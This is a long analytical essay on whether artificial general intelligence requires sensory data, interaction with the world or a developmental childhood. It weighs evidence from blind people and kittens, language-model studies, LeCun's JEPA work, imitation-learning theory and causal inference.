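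Almost all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white for camouflage, while some blind participants mistakenly said that they are black, to absorb heat in the cold. The blind participants' reasoning was sound, and polar bears do have black skin under their fur. These participants lacked a fact that they could have learned from a children's book about the Arctic.

This is good evidence against the premise that words cannot compensate for missing senses, at least for vision. It's weaker evidence against the data claim as a whole, because blind children touch, hear and move through the world from birth. Chalmers points out that even Helen Keller had touch, smell, taste and a sense of her own body, and she was not born deaf or blind. Kim and colleagues also think that people build on what they hear by fitting it into causal theories, and they doubted that the text-analysis programs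 of the time could do this. Perhaps a child needs a body to acquire those theories before language can fill in the rest.

### What networks learn from text alone

A network trained only on text is a cleaner test, since it has never had senses. Early results were mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Abdou and colleagues that language models recover parts of the structure of perceived colour from text, meaning that they tend to represent the words for similar-looking colours in similar ways. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of Llama 2, a text-trained model. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared models with people across many kinds of concept. Language alone seemed to be enough for emotion and for how noticeable things are, but it produced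 "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge".

Those models are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* tested 21 newer ones, both leading commercial models and open ones, by repeating two experiments in which psychologists had asked people to list the properties of abstract concepts. The models consistently differed from people by a large margin in how much their answers connected the concepts to experience. However, this kind of study measures resemblance to people, not ability. A model might describe *justice* without the feelings a person would mention and still draft a good contract.

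Some new evidence comes from LeCun himself. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) test whether networks trained separately on text and on images organise the world in the same way. For each item in a standard set of 1,024 images with accompanying texts, they found the ten closest neighbours according to a vision network and the ten closest according to a text network, then measured the overlap between the two lists. Chance would give about 1%. The best language model they tested, with 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), reached 15.4%, while a text network with only 109 million parameters reached 18.4%.

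The small network did better because it learned to give similar internal representations to two texts about the same scene, rather than to predict the next token. On the same collection of texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same overlap. Balestriero and LeCun also aligned the text network with an image network without any matched pairs, using only the way each network arranged its items. They then used the combination to sort pictures into 100 categories. The right category was among its top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

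So text contains more information about the visible world than language models extract from it, and a better training method can recover some of the rest. That counts against the premise that no amount of text is enough, and LeCun's co-authorship is striking. But an overlap of 18% is far from a shared picture of the world. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that text and image networks will agree under ideal conditions, including that every text fully determines the scene it describes. Proponents of the data claim deny that text is this complete, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a real caption covers only part of a photograph. Their training method also relies on knowing which texts describe the same scene, information that does not come from the texts themselves.

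### Whether general intelligence needs what text leaves out

If text does leave a permanent gap, whether it matters depends on the definition of AGI. LeCun dislikes the term and prefers "human-level AI", by which he means systems with all the capabilities of humans. His favourite examples are a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table without practice and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. A system that must drive and do housework needs sensory information almost by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give vision a tenth of the total score in their definition of AGI, and no system could earn that tenth without some way of learning to see.

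It is still unclear whether the rest of desk work needs sensorimotor data. The most direct test would be to train two models on the same text, give one of them images as well, and compare them on text-only tasks. There is little evidence of this kind. Trott describes a 2018 model that used both a large body of text and Google's image search to predict how similar people find the meanings of two words. It did best when it relied mainly on images for concrete words and mainly on text for abstract ones. Images evidently help with the meanings of words for visible things, but we can't infer much from this about whether they would improve a legal argument. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* also warns that adding sensorimotor input may not steadily bring models closer to people.

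Today's leading models have trained on images as well as text, so their success on written tasks can't show whether general intelligence needs sensorimotor data, but their failures are more useful evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 original questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544, of which 316 include an image. Four people attempted each original question, typically in about a minute, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Eighteen models then answered every question six times, without tools.

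The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, and the same five models averaged 86% on it. By this measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only groups but 64% to 89% on groups with images. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects. People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, where models did best.

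Extra reasoning did little to improve the models' performance on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Apparently, a model that has misread a picture usually cannot correct the error by reasoning longer.

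The 73% figure needs some care because images accompany 58% of the questions, and the question writers deliberately kept questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Nearly a third of all failures came from the two weakest models. Another AI model classified the errors, so that classification is approximate. Still, visual weakness is probably not just a product of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions, because *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions built around what people find easy.

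None of this strongly supports the data claim. All 18 models accept images, so their mistakes cannot come from having only read text. The mistakes suggest that learning from images has so far been harder than learning from words. Models of the same generation as those that miscount mugs also prove difficult theorems, which we would not expect if general intelligence depended on reliable perception. The models' vision is also improving quickly. The strict vision score rose from 73.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% to 62.4% between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable.

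### Models that already train on video

An obvious reply to the data claim is that developers have already met the requirement, since they now train leading models on images, and some on video as well. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the visual abilities of LLMs as "basically hacks", partly because nobody had trained them on video, but that objection no longer applies to models trained on video. According to French Tech Journal, he and Gary Marcus have since said that their criticisms were about a "pure LLM". If so, they were criticising a kind of system that the leading companies no longer build.

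Video is not in short supply either. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in 2025, trained on a million hours of it, equal to the waking hours of about 62 four-year-olds. By LeCun's figures, people upload another 16,000 hours to YouTube every 30 minutes. V-JEPA 2 is not an AGI. This doesn't refute the weak version of the claim, since an ingredient can be necessary without being sufficient, but it does mean that a shortage of footage isn't delaying AGI.

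A defender could respond that internet video is the wrong kind of data. It comes without touch or action labels, and editors have cut much of it into fragments that no child would experience. LeCun mostly blames the learning method instead. Predicting text works because the vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next token. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

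LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder converts its input into an abstract representation that can leave out unpredictable detail. A predictor then predicts the representation of a missing or future part of the input from the representation of the rest. Training penalises errors in the predicted representation rather than in individual pixels. The main danger is that the encoder learns to produce the same output for every input, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so researchers add a term to the training objective that forces the representations to vary.

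This adds a premise to the data claim, namely that general intelligence also needs a new way of learning from sensory data. Any resulting delay would depend on how long researchers take to perfect that method, and collecting more recordings would not shorten the delay.

### AMI Labs and other world models

LeCun co-founded a company on that premise, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years, most recently as chief AI scientist, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). By March 2026 AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The forecasting service FutureSearch found that as of mid-November the company had announced no products, models or benchmark results, and that its leaders did not expect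 to have anything to sell for about five years. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models and LLMs as complementary, a much milder position than LeCun's advice that anyone interested in human-level AI should not work on LLMs.

Researchers associated with LeCun have regularly published results, mostly about planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that a version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions into account needs about 16 seconds to plan each robot movement, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates the pixels of possible futures. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail, much as a traveller decides to fly to Paris before thinking about how to hail a taxi. It plans better than a single-level model while using a fraction of the computing power. In October, an AMI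 planner succeeded at 70% of tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, without extra training data.

These are real advances in efficiency, but they come from small tests that the researchers chose themselves. FutureSearch notes that *H-JEPA* compares its model only with simpler JEPAs, and that the robot planner was not tested against a leading LLM. Meanwhile, LLM-based systems have been improving on physical problems. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical situations, and Anthropic reports 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a simulated robotics benchmark. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of publicly beating the leading LLM-based systems on any widely recognised test before 2028.

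Even a clear win for AMI on robot planning would not settle the question about desk work. The planning results do support the strong version of the data claim for physical tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* describes an analysis that attributes JEPAs' ability to plan to the combination of predicting abstract representations and taking actions into account. This suggests that watching alone would not be enough for a system that has to decide how to move. However, there may be an easier way to get action labels. LeCun presented research at Brown on inferring hidden actions from video, so that a network watching a hand knock over a glass could estimate the movement that caused it. If that becomes reliable, developers could label the video they already have, and the strong version of the claim might take little longer to satisfy than the weak one.

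## The claim that it needs real-time interaction with the world

The interaction claim adds the premise that a learner becomes generally intelligent only by choosing actions and observing their consequences, so that what it observes next depends on what it has just done. On this view, learning from videos would not be enough even if developers could label every video with the movements behind it, because the system would still be learning from someone else's actions. The same view implies that a person who has watched a thousand hours of driving still can't drive, and that another thousand hours would not help much.

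### From Brooks's robots to the "era of experience"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for this claim by building robots. AI researchers in the 1980s usually had a robot construct an internal model of its surroundings, plan inside the model, and only then move. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) instead described robots made of simple layers that ran in parallel, each connecting sensing directly to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices, where people move the chairs and a stored map soon goes out of date. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can check where a chair is by looking again. A companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), makes situatedness (dealing directly with the here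 and now) and embodiment the two cornerstones of this approach.

Brooks claimed that robots can do without central internal models and that intelligence depends on constant feedback from the world. The first claim has held up poorly, since many of the most capable robots of 2026 run on large pretrained networks, and the second doesn't depend on it. However, to get from robots that wander around an office to general intelligence, Brooks relied on an evolutionary argument like Moravec's, that language and reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a creature could move and react. Language models acquired these abilities in the opposite order, with language and reasoning first.

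Enactivism, a philosophical tradition, makes the stronger claim that perceiving is a kind of acting. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, explain this through *sensorimotor contingencies*, the regular ways sensation changes with movement. For example, when the eyes move left, objects in view shift right. Turning the head changes the timing and loudness of a sound at each ear, which helps a listener locate it. On this account, perceiving means having mastered these patterns and using them, as people do when they lean in to see a detail.

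Rafiee and Sutton take from other enactivist writers the example of a system that has learned from video how traffic lights behave. It can predict that red will follow yellow, but it can't respond when the light breaks or somebody needs to stop the traffic, because it has learned the sequence and not how to change it. They call this a difference of kind rather than of accuracy. If the difference doesn't affect performance, the system might do every desk job perfectly while failing to "perceive", and AGI would not be delayed. But the claim that the system can't respond to a broken light sounds like a prediction about performance. That prediction looks doubtful for language models, because people have written at length about what to do at a broken traffic light.

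A strict enactivist would not be satisfied by a robot either. Living things maintain themselves, so success and failure matter to their survival, and enactivists think this makes the world meaningful to living things. A reinforcement learning agent evaluates its actions by their results, but its designer chooses which results count as good. Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest it could involve the state of its battery or the integrity of its hardware. The requirement is too vague for anyone to estimate how long it would take to meet.

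The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel, is aimed at companies that hope to reach AGI by joining models of text, images and actions. Spiegel discusses a network that researchers trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, which suggested that it had built a model of the board. But Spiegel notes that a list of moves fully determines an Othello board, while no description fully determines the physical world. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. The network had also learned rules that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty whenever a certain other move came first. Spiegel suspects that language models likewise rely on an enormous collection of such rules.

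Spiegel's alternative is to treat embodiment and interaction as primary. One perception system would process text, images and video, and one action system would write, handle objects and navigate. Much of this proposal is about how to arrange a network, and developers could adopt it without letting the network act on anything while it learns. Spiegel's conclusion that AGI needs a physical understanding of the world also follows partly from the definition, which requires an AGI to repair cars, untie knots and prepare food. The remaining argument is that today's models copy concepts people have already formed and never learn to form their own. Because this argument is about how minds work, it applies to desk work as well.

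Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, develop that argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* without requiring a body. They think that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level" but probably cannot go far beyond them, and that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. Their remedy is to train the learner on its own experience, because only that data gets better as the learner does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced a hundred million more by trying out proofs in a program that checks them.

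Silver and Sutton also imagine an AI that had learned only from people who lived 5,000 years ago. It might have explained physical events by spirits living in objects. An AI trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have reasoned like Newton. People moved past each stage by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton think that a system that can't do the same will only repeat what people already believe.

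This is a good argument about *superhuman* intelligence, which is what Silver and Sutton are discussing. AGI only has to match people, and they concede that imitation can achieve much of that. But people also discover new things. If an AGI must match a working scientist, it has to be able to test ideas against something other than human opinion.

### How small errors compound

There is also a mathematical argument that copying an expert's recorded behaviour is not enough. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do at the edge of the road. Sooner or later the network steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge. There it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

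Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get, building on earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. In situations that the expert would meet, the imitator chooses a wrong action with probability ε.
2. A task with T steps gives it T chances to make a first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most about T × ε.
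3. After that mistake, it may be in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task and go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.
4. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about T × ε × T, or T²ε.

There are tasks on which an imitator really does this badly, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The network first learns to imitate recordings of an expert performing the task. Then the network performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it gets into, including those caused by its mistakes, with the action the expert would have taken there. The network trains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. Because the network trains on the situations that its own behaviour leads to, the expected extra cost grows as u × T × ε, where ε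 is the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the imitator errs once in a thousand steps and an expert could recover from any mistake at a cost of two steps (u = 2), the bounds compare like this:

| Length of task | Imitation from recordings (T²ε) | With interactive correction (uTε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.02 |
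| 100 steps | 10 | 0.2 |
| 300 steps | 90 | 0.6 |

Interactive correction has this advantage only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. A driver who drifts can steer back, but someone who drops a glass can't undo it. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the guaranteed bound is no better than T²ε. The linear bound also assumes that the learner can achieve a low error rate across the wider range of situations it must handle.

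Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a program learned to steer along a track floating in space from a person's demonstrations. More laps of expert driving did not help a program that only imitated recordings, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 one-lap rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one, but programs that trained on their own mistakes learned to get free.

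These experiments fit the interaction claim well, but the squared term is less fundamental than it looked. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation from recordings when the network is trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Language models train on the same kind of objective. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner uses a single policy throughout that is flexible enough to match the expert's. Without further assumptions, interaction with the expert can't improve on that. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already shown that methods such as DAgger do no better than plain imitation in the worst case. Foster and colleagues still think interaction probably helps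 in practice, for reasons the existing theory is too coarse to capture.

The theoretical results are worse for physical movement. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the reassuring results require the imitator to match the expert's choices exactly most of the time. This is possible when the choices are words or chess moves, but a steering angle can take any value within a range, so the imitator is always slightly off. They prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, whatever method the imitator used to learn from the recordings, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves.

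The proof covers imitators that respond smoothly and more or less predictably to their current situation, but many robots already work differently. They commit to short sequences of actions, which is called action chunking, or use networks that choose among several quite different movements. In simulations of an artificial problem built to be hard, both methods reduced the error. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both action chunking and broader data collection, and describes earlier work that added noise while the expert was demonstrating. The noise pushes the expert off course, so the recordings show how to recover.

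In that case the learner still hasn't acted, because somebody else made the better recordings. This remedy therefore meets the data claim but not the interaction claim. Compounding errors are thus a practical reason to let a learner make its own mistakes, and a strong one for robots, but they don't show that it has to.

### Why watching does not reveal causes

A second formal argument concerns causes. Suppose a camera has recorded a building's warning lamp and water pump for years. The two are always on or off together, and they are on half the time. At least three causal arrangements would produce this recording, and they differ in what happens if an engineer forces the lamp on.

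| Arrangement | What the camera records | If someone forces the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp's circuit starts the pump | Always both on or both off | The pump always runs |
| The pump powers the lamp | Always both on or both off | The pump runs half the time |
| A hidden timer controls both | Always both on or both off | The pump runs half the time |

Another ten years of footage would not help, because all three arrangements would produce the same footage. Forcing the lamp on distinguishes the first arrangement from the other two, and forcing the pump on distinguishes the second from the third. Statisticians distinguish between *observing* that a variable has some value and *intervening* to give it that value. Observation alone does not in general determine what an intervention would do, although it sometimes can with extra assumptions.

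The computer scientist Judea Pearl concludes from this that a machine learning system that only fits patterns in observed data stays on the lowest of three levels of causal knowledge, whatever its training objective. The levels, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention, and counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had gone differently). If language models were such systems, they could never learn what would happen if somebody acted, and they would be useless for planning.

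### Recordings of other people's experiments

The argument has a gap, because text and video are full of other people's interventions. A lab report says that the chemist added acid and the solution turned red. A programmer's forum post says that changing one line stopped the crash. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental results still come from an intervention, even for someone who only reads about them. If the camera had filmed an engineer forcing the lamp on at some random moments and the pump on at others, a viewer could have worked out which of the three arrangements was in place.

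Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a learner could pick up the method of experimenting by watching, and then apply it to something new. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each system. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to test its effects, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert's actions from recordings, without taking any of its own. D never influenced E in the training examples, even indirectly. In the test, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the causal path from that influence to E.

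The network earned close to the best possible reward. It carried out the experiments, found the link that had never existed in its training data, and used it. Its choices were much closer to the optimal strategy than to simple rules of thumb or strategies based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered at a time, it also experimented correctly on combinations that it had never seen an expert try.

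They then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, it could solve cases where the answer was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These were tiny systems with simple causal links. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to have more robust strategies, and they cite evidence that people, animals and machines often learn faster that way. They also found that the network had to intervene *during the test* to identify the new links, as one would expect from the lamp and pump.

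That last finding suggests two versions of the interaction claim. An intelligent system may need to act on the world while it is learning to think, or it may only need to be able to act once it is in use. The causal argument establishes the second version, since nobody can discover how an unfamiliar machine is wired without touching it or asking someone who has. This requirement adds almost no delay to AGI, because developers can connect a finished model to tools in an afternoon.

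### Kittens

The most famous evidence that acting matters during learning comes from cats. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They raised most of the pairs in the dark until the kittens were 8 to 12 weeks old, then put each pair in a kind of carousel for three hours a day and returned them to the dark between sessions. One kitten wore a harness and walked freely. Its movements turned a bar that carried the other kitten along in a small gondola, so both had nearly the same visual experience, but only the walking kitten controlled it.

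Held and Hein tested each pair of kittens once the active one stretched out its paws when lowered towards a surface. The passive kittens failed to do this. They also used a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far beneath it on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passive ones chose the deep side about half the time.

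This is good evidence that kittens need more than seeing to learn to guide their movements by sight. The passive kittens could walk about in the dark, so they had experience of both moving and seeing, but not of the connection between the two. In the terms of the data claim, they had video without action labels. A kitten can get action-labelled data only by acting, but a network can get it from someone else's robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network would have to act for itself.

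The cause of the deficit is also disputed. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk around still learned to avoid the deep side if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing round a track. Held and Hein's passive kittens may simply have stopped paying attention. Their deficit was also temporary, since they passed the tests after 48 hours of moving freely in a lighted room. If machines were like kittens in this respect, a short period of interaction after a long period of watching might be enough.

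### People who can move very little

If general intelligence required a great deal of physical action during childhood, people who have never been able to move much should score lower on intelligence tests. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, in many cases so early that the child never walks. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease, 45 of their healthy siblings and 59 unrelated healthy children. The tests required little movement, such as choosing the piece that completes a pattern. Those with the disease had an average IQ of about 110, compared with 107 for the siblings and 104 for the unrelated children. Studies of the most severe form have found lower scores, although illness and years of mechanical ventilation could explain some of the difference.

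According to one theory, people understand what someone else is doing by simulating the movement with their own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 with people who were born without arms or with severely shortened ones, and who had never made the movements being studied. Across eight experiments, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions about as well as other people did, though there was some variation between individuals. They had learned about reaching and grasping largely by watching others.

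Together with the case of Madeleine, this makes it very unlikely that human-level intelligence depends on walking or working hands. But it doesn't refute the interaction claim, because a child who cannot crawl still moves her eyes, cries, smiles and talks, and people respond. She can ask for a cup and learn how people react when she leaves out "please". No child has ever grown up without affecting anything, and deliberately raising one that way would be unethical, so evidence from people can't show that intelligence is possible without any interaction.

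But it does weaken the case for requiring *physical* interaction in particular. A child with very little strength acts on the world largely by communicating, and other people carry out the physical actions. If words that get a parent to fetch a cup count as actions, there is a good case for also counting commands that get a computer to open a file.

### Does software count as a world?

Oren Etzioni made a similar case against Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that they need robots to do so. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, because nobody built it for the experiment, other people are using it, and it changes while the agent is at work. A robot is not sufficient either, as the robot vacuum cleaner shows. Software is also far cheaper to experiment with.

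The two formal arguments are a fair test of whether Etzioni was right, because they specify what interaction is supposed to provide. The argument about compounding errors requires that the learner's actions affect the situations it faces next. An agent that deletes the wrong file is in a situation that no expert's recordings cover, and it can practise recovering from it. The argument about causes requires that the learner can change one thing and see what else changes, which is how programmers find bugs. A computer meets both conditions. Both arguments require that a consequence follows each action and that the next action can take account of it, but neither depends on matter or clock time. Real time becomes a limit only when the world in question can't run any faster.

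Ma and Narayanan accept digital environments for much the same reason. Silver and Sutton do too, and they count running code, calling other programs and operating a computer through its screen as actions. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools has a body.

If interacting with software counts, developers have been meeting the requirement for some time. Reinforcement learning is now a normal part of training, as the first section described, and it involves the loop of action and feedback that the claim requires. By 2025, according to Silver and Sutton, coding models were already improving by running their programs and observing the results, whereas earlier models had mostly copied human examples of tool use. A defender of the claim can attribute some of the progress since then to this kind of interaction, because models have advanced furthest in mathematics and programming,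 where feedback is immediate.

This is only a partial fulfilment, because Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, whereas models in 2025 mostly dealt with short episodes and carried little or nothing over from one to the next. They also want "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's consequences rather than from a person's opinion of it beforehand. Even an expert's rating of a cake is grounded only if they have eaten it, not if they have just read the recipe. Proof checkers and software tests provide such signals in seconds, but sales figures, exam results and a patient's resting heart rate take weeks or months. An agent that had to learn management by trial and error would have to wait for quarterly results even if it worked entirely on a computer, so slow feedback can cause delay even when no body is involved.

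The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests an aspect of interaction that exam questions miss. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. Lampinen's networks had to do something similar with their five variables. A model that plays badly is poor at learning through interaction, which would be a serious shortcoming in an AGI. But the games are software, so a poor score isn't evidence that the model needs a robot. A good score would show that a system can learn to explore unfamiliar worlds without ever having had one.

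### If only physical contact counts

Someone who denies that software counts as a world must also show that physical interaction teaches something general intelligence requires and that a learner can't get it from software, recordings of other people's physical interactions, or both together. None of the arguments above establishes this. The result about exponential errors comes closest, because it applies to continuous movement and not to words. It supports the claim for threading a needle, but not for drafting a contract or designing a bridge on a screen, where a slightly wrong hand movement doesn't affect the outcome.

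Software probably differs most from the physical world in how rarely it surprises a learner. People wrote every program, and most of what happens inside a computer follows rules that somebody could look up. The physical world has no such documentation, and a learner that has only met predictable environments may never have had to revise its basic assumptions. This argument has some merit, but a system can get surprises from the physical world without a body of its own. Silver and Sutton suggest an AI scientist that reads environmental sensors, operates a telescope remotely, or directs a robotic arm in a laboratory. It could also email instructions to a technician. All of these would provide the physical feedback that some people think intelligence needs, though they would not satisfy someone who thinks it needs limbs.

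Silver and Sutton expect the physical world to slow AI progress. An AI that designs a new drug still has to wait for the trials, and they think such waits may act as a natural brake on how fast AI improves itself. This would delay AGI only if an AI had to go through a large number of slow experiments to become intelligent in the first place. A human chemist waiting for trial results is already intelligent, and if an AGI is in the same position, slow experiments limit only what it can discover after it arrives.

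## The claim that it needs a developmental history

The development claim adds three premises to the interaction claim. The learner must start immature, with limited senses, movements or memory. Its experiences must come in a certain order, so that each stage prepares it for the next. The same learner must also carry what it learns at each stage into the next. An agent that practises a million unconnected tasks in random order satisfies the interaction claim but not the development claim.

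Robots built on pretrained models get their concepts from language and then use them to control a body, whereas children form concepts from bodily experience before they learn language. Bakshi (2026) calls this reversal a "developmental inversion" in *What General Intelligence Requires*.

The claim has a causal version and a constitutive one. According to the causal version, only a developmental history produces general intelligence. According to the constitutive version, a mind without such a history would not count as intelligent, whatever it could do. Experiments can provide evidence for or against only the causal version.

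### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine began as a way to save labour. Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass what people now call the Turing test, and he was writing about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could just about manage it:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

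This assumed that no work would be thrown away, and Turing wanted a quicker method. He proposed programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but would also need some kind of language because they carry very little information.

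Turing was therefore claiming at most that a developmental history was a practical necessity, and he gave the body little part in it. The machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes, which did not worry him, because Helen Keller's education had shown that two-way communication of some kind was enough. He was unsure whether to start with something very abstract, such as chess, or to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both.

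Language models followed neither route, but they resemble his notebook quite closely. A fairly short program sets up an enormous number of blank weights, and training on text fills them in. If the purpose of a childhood is to avoid writing an adult mind by hand, this method also achieves that.

### Six lessons from babies

*The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Smith and Gasser, 2005) argues for a stronger claim, that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to the flexible, inventive intelligence of humans. Its six lessons for building intelligent machines are to use several senses at once, develop incrementally, rely on the physical world, explore, live among people, and learn a language.

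In their account, order matters because each new ability changes what a baby experiences. Once babies can reach, they can see and feel the same object together, and once they can crawl, they see a room from many positions. In one of their examples, an experimenter hides a toy in one place several times, then hides it somewhere else while the baby watches. Babies of 8 to 10 months usually search in the old place. They stop making this mistake at about the time they start to move around on their own, and younger babies improved early when researchers put them in wheeled walkers. In another experiment, 8-month-olds had either transparent or opaque buckets among their toys at home. A month later, those with the transparent buckets could find the opening in a clear box and get a toy out, while the others kept trying to reach straight through the plastic.

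Both experiments show that a particular experience brings on a particular skill, but not that a child who misses the experience ends up less intelligent. Children whose muscles were too weak for them ever to walk had normal IQs, which suggests that missing such an experience doesn't lower intelligence. Smith and Gasser also describe evidence against the idea that every child must take the same path to a skill. Researchers followed four babies week by week as they learned to reach. Some flailed their arms and had to learn to calm them, while others sat placidly and had to learn to lift them. All four ended up reaching in much the same way.

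### Cog and the iCub

Two large projects tried to apply such ideas to robots. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) proposed a five-year project at MIT to build humanoid robots that would learn to "think" by using their bodily experience in more and more abstract tasks. MIT News described the robot, called Cog, as a serious attempt at something approaching general-purpose cognitive abilities. The plan for 1993 to 1997 started with eye movements and reaching and went on to "proto language", "symbolization" and "imagination". Brooks and Stein expected to make only limited progress, and thought most of the benefit would come from the attempt.

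Work on Cog lasted about ten years, until 2003. *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks, 2005) lists what Cog learned in the later years. It could roughly copy a person's arm movements. It learned to recognise its own arm by matching what it saw with what its joints sensed, and it found the edges of objects by tapping them and watching what moved. A trainer could teach it simple arm and hand actions by touch. Kismet, a related robot with an expressive face, could tell praise from scolding by tone of voice and take turns in a wordless conversation. These are abilities that infants have, and they fall far short of imagination.

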